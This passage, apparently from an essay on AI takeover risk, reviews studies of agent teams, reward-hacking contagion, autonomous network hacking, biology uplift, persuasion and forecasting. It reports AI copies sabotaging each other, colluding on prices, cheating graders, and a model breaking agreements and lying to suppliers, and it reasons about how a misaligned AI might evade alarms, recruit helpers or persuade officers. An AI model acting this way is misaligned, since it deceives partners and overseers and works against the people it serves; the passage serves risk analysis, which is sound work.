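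The extra agents were very inefficient, though. Because they started in stages, the team of 1,024 worked about 800 times as many hours as the single agent, but its score was only 1.6 times as high. If the score measured output, the crowding exponent λ would be about 0.07, below the lowest of Kortum's estimates from patents. That is probably too low, since the remaining tests are likely to be harder, but it is far below 1, the value at which a thousand workers would do a thousand times the work of one.

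The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues held computing power equal, while Zhan and colleagues held time equal. When cost matters, small teams still look best. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. That result would matter to an attacker who had to rent every chip, but one that had taken over a data centre and expected to lose it by morning would care more about what 1,024 agents can do in six hours.

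Zhan and colleagues' results also weaken the objection that nobody could manage a huge new workforce. With 128 agents, the copies began to pick reviewers who had relevant experience and to reuse procedures that had worked. With 1,024, several copies specialised in merging other agents' code, and a copy that needed code merged would write to a few of them and use the first to reply. But this took place within six hours, on a board that every agent could read, in a project that nobody was trying to stop.

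Teams did much worse when they had no test of whether their work was good. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The older models made many conflicting changes and left them unmerged. Most of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the newest, Claude Sonnet 5, both worked on shared files and got its changes merged.

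How well AI agents cooperate is therefore still changing from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams then relied on elaborate prompts, and predicts that this won't last. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers teams of up to seven agents, finds that bigger teams helped only when the underlying model was good enough. Today's models have uneven abilities, so their failures as a team may not carry over to copies of a model that matches experts at everything, including running a project.

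### Copies that get in each other's way

Anthropic tested what happens when copies of the same model have conflicting instructions. Three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. They soon mistook each other's interference for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

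The outcome depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one copy had first won by force. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all in most runs. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to test which version ran best, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for. Copies with identical weights still fought, but some could negotiate an end to the fight without asking the people they worked for, an ability that would be useful in a plot.

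Similar agents can also act alike without bargaining. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each seeking its own profit, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list. In other experiments, their similarity hurt them. Copies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, all betrayed each other at the same moment. Copies that shared a job queue flooded it, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Copies in the same position tend to make the same move, whether or not it helps them as a group.

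### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how one agent's bad conduct affects the rest. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and registered the plans in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests required a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

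Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of its copies cheated. In teams, each copy could open a record of its teammates' code, which usually showed whether the automatic check had accepted or rejected it. These are the rates from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
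| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of a teammate's cheat partly as permission to cheat. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. But the record also showed agents how to pass the faulty test, since a teammate's cheat was the only code in it that did. That would help explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

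Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so size alone doesn't explain the cheating.

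These agents faced the same problem, saw the same shortcut and took it, without a plan, a leader or a secret agreement. So copies can misbehave together without conspiring, but only in a limited way. A cheat benefits each agent that copies it, whatever the others do, whereas joining a revolt benefits an agent only if enough others join too, and the first to move take the greatest risk. Cheating could therefore spread through a group in which a revolt would never start. Even so, a developer who tested the copies one at a time would have recorded a rate of 7% and badly underestimated how much the team would cheat.

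How far cheating spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat, so copies of a single model don't always act the same way.

The habit of cheating did not last well either. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The influence seems to have been mostly in the context, which overseers can clear.

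All of this evidence comes from short programming tasks with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents that found an unauthorised message board in July 2026 were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

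Honest copies could do much to stop cheating from spreading if they spoke up early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater in an unlabelled record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a warning, so a faulty check did more damage than the first cheater could have done alone.

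## Tests of narrow skills in hacking, biology and research

AI models in 2026 are better than the best humans at some tasks and far worse at others, so a human-level cap describes them poorly. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, but one of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2, still does worse than professionals on most ordinary freelance jobs.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, introduced a test that gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model reached 41.3% at its high-effort setting, while the other three models with a score got 18% to 21%. Fable 5.2 also scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam,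 a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Few freelancers could match that exam score, but their work was still better than the model's on nearly six in ten projects.

### Measuring the jagged profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this unevenness. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 100 on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests.

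| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This scale shows a model's weaknesses better than its strengths. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proves a famous conjecture can't score higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised know-how, which would include most of what a hacker or a virologist knows. The scores are also more than a year old.

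The total also depends on how one adds up the abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent, however many points it collects elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the single total with scores for a range of exponents p. The standard formula of this kind, for n abilities with scores x₁ to xₙ, is

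M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The same test results can give GPT-5 an overall score anywhere from zero to almost 100%, depending on p. With p = 1, the score is the ordinary average, 57%. As p rises, the best abilities count for more, and the overall score approaches GPT-5's highest score on any ability, 100%. As p falls, the worst abilities count for more, and the overall score is zero once p reaches zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories.

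### One skill or every skill

The choice of exponent matters for catastrophe too. Some people think a single superhuman skill is enough if it provides a way to cause disaster. Sotala's "crucial capabilities" are skills of this kind.

Others think a plan's chance of success depends mostly on the weakest skill it needs. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an AI has a 99% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The plan then works 4.8% of the time. Making the AI perfect at the four easy steps raises this to only 5%, while improving its chance at the hard step to 50% raises the plan's chance to 48%. If the hard step is growing a microbe or winning over a general, better hacking barely improves the plan's chance of success.

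I think both views are right, but about different things. An attacker can choose among plans, and within each plan the weakest necessary skill sets the limit. The danger is therefore roughly

the maximum, over all plans, of the minimum, over the skills that the plan needs.

An AI with uneven skills is dangerous if at least one plan for causing a catastrophe requires only the skills it is good at. Such a plan might exist even if the AI has many weaknesses, but a single weakness could rule out every plan if they all require that skill.

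An attacker can also get help with its weaknesses, most easily from tools. Memory faked with a very long context or outside storage is as useful to an attacker as real memory, if it works. Reynolds complains that models use these methods to "fake persistence", which is a fair complaint about a test of intelligence. Freelancers were paid to do every project in the Remote Labor Index, so an AI with money could hire people to do the projects it can't. Other models, especially specialised ones for science, might fill further gaps if they didn't refuse.

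This reply works best for jobs that look innocent by themselves. An accountant can help a plot after seeing only a few invoices, but a strategist has to know the plan to judge it, and might then report it. The AI also has to recognise good work, and an AI that is bad at judging people will probably be bad at choosing an adviser on people. So I expect an attacker to find it much easier to buy memory, design work and laboratory labour than judgement.

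### Hacking a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small, weakly defended range whose builders had planted a way in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

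AISI spent the next months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed its design, and it contains no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

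Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%, since a model with that rate would manage such a streak only 5% of the time, but this is only one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, some of which matter more than others for the question of takeover.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This matters a lot when judging the risk from criminals, who would have to get round those safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of such attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards offer less protection if the model itself is misaligned, because they are meant to stop other people from misusing it. Monitoring by the developer would still help in that case, as long as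 the model runs on the developer's servers.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside. However, a misaligned AI might not have to break in, since companies already give AI agents access to their internal systems.

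The lack of active defenders seems to me the most important condition. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network and responded. So the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, or what they could have done once detected. The security company Irregular tested separate skills in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, scored almost the same on evasion, at 51%.

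Hacking ability is therefore jagged too, and evasion may be the weakest skill that a secret plot needs. An attacker with a 52% chance of getting past each of five alarms would get past all five about 4% of the time. (This is only an illustration, because the benchmark score is not a probability of this kind.) A criminal who doesn't care which company pays could accept those odds, but an AI that had to get into one particular military network probably could not, and its failed attempts would alert the defenders.

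Evaluators disagree somewhat about how well defended a target these models can beat. Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". AISI says its results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra starting access in AISI's tests may also have helped the models.

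None of this shows that the models hack better than the best people. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and the range took five months to build, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building it. AISI did see the models form hypotheses, run experiments and make their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. That sounds like what a good human researcher does. No human team could match the price of $168 per attempt, though. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 60,000 attempts of this size, so the result fits the argument from numbers at least as well as the argument from superhuman skill.

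### Attack against AI-assisted defence

Defenders have been using the same models. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month.

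*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave the attackers no ability that typical attackers lacked before.

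This is about what one would expect from a large number of human-level hackers. Most organisations have old, known weaknesses, and until recently there weren't enough attackers to exploit them all.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the system that runs its wards. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. But defenders own the source code and can search it for flaws before release, and they usually get the best models first.

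Models that anyone can download trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to an AISI analysis described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on these downloadable models. If the gap stays the same, a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available for download by mid-2027. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

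I don't think anyone can say yet whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the long run. In the short run, AI-assisted defence protects well-run organisations much better than neglected ones, and an attacker looking for money or spare servers can target the neglected ones.

### A trial with 153 novices

Biology is the usual example of a skill that could be used to kill a very large number of people, and it is much harder to test. Leading models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such AI models help novices in a real laboratory.

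Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the methods.

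The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

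So the trial shows that AI's effect was probably not huge, but AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through the steps of nearly every task, even when they did not finish.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and the novices couldn't tell that they were wrong. Two in five participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture, so the models received no images of what was going wrong.

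In the trial, the novices were in charge and asked for help when they thought of it. An AI that ran its own project and relied on people for physical work would give the orders, demand photographs and notice when a step had gone wrong. It could also look for trained technicians instead of novices. Both differences suggest that the trial understates the danger. But Hong and colleagues gave people a fully equipped laboratory and never asked them to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one complete project, whereas people carrying out a real plot would have to set up the laboratory and do all of this work in secret.

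Recruiting more novices would help an AI only a little. If the same 5% success rate held, an AI that recruited a hundred could expect about five to finish the tasks, and any of the hundred could talk to the police.

### What developers say about biological risk

The models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts that model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion and said that several of the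 earlier model's weaknesses remained.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened.

The CB-1 verdict is consistent with the trial, because Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models the novices used, and because giving meaningful help takes less than getting a novice through a whole project. Anthropic made these judgements about its own product, and it has a commercial reason to play down the risk, though a CB-1 verdict obliges it to add safeguards that annoy some customers.

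CB-2 is close to the human-level cap for this one field. An AI that matched the best human experts at everything could replace rare experts, at least in the thinking part of the work. If Anthropic is right that current models can't, tests of them will understate what the AI in Karnofsky's argument could do.

### Why the laboratory slows everything down

An AI that could replace the experts would still struggle with the rest of the work. Part of that work requires what Hong and colleagues call tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists could also read the literature, but their biological programme still failed.

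Slow feedback may be an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a hacking agent learns something from an attempt every minute, but a biologist has to wait three days for cells to grow. The agent gets 900 chances to correct itself in a 15-hour run, while the biologist gets about 18 in eight weeks. Extra copies of the AI could run more experiments at once only if somebody bought the equipment and supplies.

Better robots would partly remove this limit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, while the other models in Anthropic's comparison scored 28% to 39%. A simulation is much tidier than a laboratory bench, but given a gap that large, it would be unwise to rely for long on AI being unable to do physical work.

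### Research

Skill at AI research would be a special case, because an AI that had it could build a successor smarter than the best humans. Results so far are uneven, as they are for other skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. But in September, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

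A model can solve open problems in physics and still not replace the staff. This is probably partly because its successes were easy to check, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding which problem is worth a month of scarce computing time. The September assessment may already understate what models can do, though, since Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 did.

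### What a single skill could do

A narrow skill could more plausibly cause mass deaths than any other kind of catastrophe. A contagious disease spreads without further decisions by whoever released it, so an attacker with enough biological skill would need little strategic ability after the release, though it would need human helpers or good robots before it. Hacking could also kill many people, for instance by cutting off electricity in winter, but engineers would start repairing the damage immediately. To kill ten million people, the attack would have to disable systems in many places at once and keep them disabled for weeks. Zero Energy contained no power stations, so it provides little evidence about how hard that would be.

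Extinction is much less likely to follow from one skill, because even an expert-level biologist may not be able to make anything that reaches every isolated group of survivors. Keeping AI no smarter than the best humans does seem to protect us from extinction, unless biology becomes one of the narrow skills at which AI is superhuman.

An AI would need more than one exceptional skill to take over suddenly. Hacking could get it money, servers and secrets, and perhaps control of some weapons, but to keep power it would also need to persuade people and judge its opponents well.

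Gradual disempowerment would also require broad ability, because people would hand over their work only to AI that was good at most of it. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is more worrying for that outcome than anything the models did to AISI's network.

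## Tests of persuasion, forecasting and strategy

The earlier sorting of the steps in a takeover relied mostly on arguments about how well AI could persuade people and judge its opponents, but some test results are now available. AI already persuades and forecasts about as well as the best humans or better, at least on the kinds of tasks researchers have tested. There is much less evidence about strategy.

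### Out-arguing people

The first persuasion trials compared AI with amateur debaters. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents saw the person's age, gender, politics and other basic facts. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

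*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that a calculation error had made the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts appear statistically significant when it was not. The original result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that AI is good at tailoring arguments to individuals.

The humans in those debates had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. The study had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a human or Claude tried to steer them by chat. They gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.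 However, Claude's influence faded over the ten questions and the humans' did not, apparently because people noticed that Claude's advice was unreliable. An AI that had to deceive the same colleagues for years would have to avoid this loss of influence.

The largest study of what makes an AI persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of the resulting factual claims were inaccurate.

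Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences in context explained much of the disagreement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used much stronger human opponents, recruiting 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap only slightly. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

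The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This superhuman result is therefore compatible with the human-level cap, which compares an AI with experts who have the same working time. The AI's speed still matters to the person in the chat, because a debater would need almost nine minutes to write as much as the AI did in one reply.

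The trial covered only typed conversations between strangers, and people could not paste in prepared text. A friend, or a commander soldiers have known for years, might still be more persuasive than any AI.

### From an opinion to a costly act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which takes more commitment than moving a slider on a survey. Across two studies with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

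The methods that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore be good at getting sympathisers to act. There is less reason to think it could recruit a loyal officer, who would have to change sides and then take a serious risk.

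The 2026 trial with the debaters also measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

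Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The trial shows that AI can beat professionals at persuading people to give away small sums, which makes the prediction less likely to hold. It doesn't refute the prediction, since few people would regard giving 21p to charity as a sacrifice.

Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to the model or read one-sided information cards about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model was often better than the cards at changing beliefs, but it made people significantly more willing to commit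 money only in the investment task, where they could stake a small bonus. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, raised the share of its public policy replies containing them from 9% to 30% but did not make it more effective on that topic. Google DeepMind (2026) had already begun to track harmful manipulation as a possible dangerous capability of its models by the time it published the study.

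The test closest to an actual con had only 22 participants. In Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues' *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), they exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%. The human partners had only six hours of training. They also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity app, so part of the difference may be due to the apps.

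No one in these trials was asked to break the law, betray an employer or risk prison, and no ethics board would allow it. Romance scammers persuade some victims to hand over their savings, so getting people to act against their own interests doesn't require superhuman persuasion. The trials don't show how often an AI would succeed with such requests, or whether its advantage over people would grow or disappear as the requests became more serious.

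### A million good persuaders or one brilliant one

Suppose a brilliant manipulator wins over half of the people it approaches, and a good persuader wins over one in a hundred. If a plot needs one particular officer, the manipulator is 50 times as likely to succeed. But if any one of 500 officers will do, copies of the good persuader can approach them all and have a 99% chance of winning over at least one.

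They would also be refused hundreds of times. If each refusal has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the formula used earlier for attempts that can fail publicly gives the good persuader only about a 50% chance of success, even with unlimited officers to try, compared with 99% for the manipulator. Making more attempts is therefore a poor substitute for exceptional skill when the request itself is incriminating.

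Using many copies of an AI to persuade people works much better when the request is innocent, because people don't report a chatbot to the police for arguing for lower taxes. A million copies that each held one 14-minute conversation at a time could get through about 100 million conversations a day, which no human manipulator could do, however gifted. A small average shift in opinion would not get a guard to open a door, but it might decide a close election or whether a law on AI passes.

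People would have to be willing to talk to the AI, though. Participants in these trials were paid, and most voters would rather do other things than debate policy with a machine. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant that people consult every day might renew the effect, but nobody has tested this over months. Political opponents could also use AI to argue the other side, so mass persuasion would be most dangerous if one AI, or one company, controlled most of the conversations.

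### Forecasting against the best humans

Anyone plotting a catastrophe needs to predict how people will react, and ForecastBench is the most direct test of whether AI can forecast as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks for probabilities of events that have not happened yet and scores them once the outcomes are known. Some questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar sites.

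An earlier report on the test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that then occurs scores 0.09. The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026.

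AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

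The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that the superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, so the comparison with newer AI systems relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute agrees that the extrapolation is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in July that the very best human forecasters were still narrowly ahead and might remain so for about six months.

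Another objection, which matters more for a takeover, is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten that price. An AI could therefore do about as well as superforecasters on these questions by staying close to a price set by other people. A plotter would have no such price when predicting how a particular general would respond to a forged order.

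The results do not yet show whether it is possible to forecast much better than the best human teams. The AI Futures Project thinks it is, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. AI forecasting may have reached its limit, or it may keep improving and pass the human level. Scores over the next year or two should help to show which.

Even a clear lead on ForecastBench would be incomplete evidence that an AI could plot successfully, because the events being forecast don't respond to the forecaster. A plotter's opponents would change their behaviour once they suspected something, and they could consult equally good forecasting systems.

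### Strategy against rivals

By 2022, AI could bargain and scheme quite well within fixed rules. That year, Meta's program CICERO played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and often betray each other. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. CICERO combined a language model with a separate planning program and could only play Diplomacy.

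General-purpose models now face longer tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its records total many millions of tokens.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing simulated vending machines and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

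So a current model can pretend to cooperate while it works against its partners, which is part of strategic ability. But no people played, so the test didn't compare the models with a good human manager. For the version without competitors, Andon Labs had calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year. Rivals who share the same customers would each earn less, but the winner fell far enough short of that figure to suggest that it missed some opportunities.

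Models from three companies failed to keep an agreement on soft drink prices that would probably have benefited them all. This is mildly reassuring, because a revolt by different AIs would require much more trust. Copies of a single model might coordinate better, as some of Anthropic's experiments suggest.

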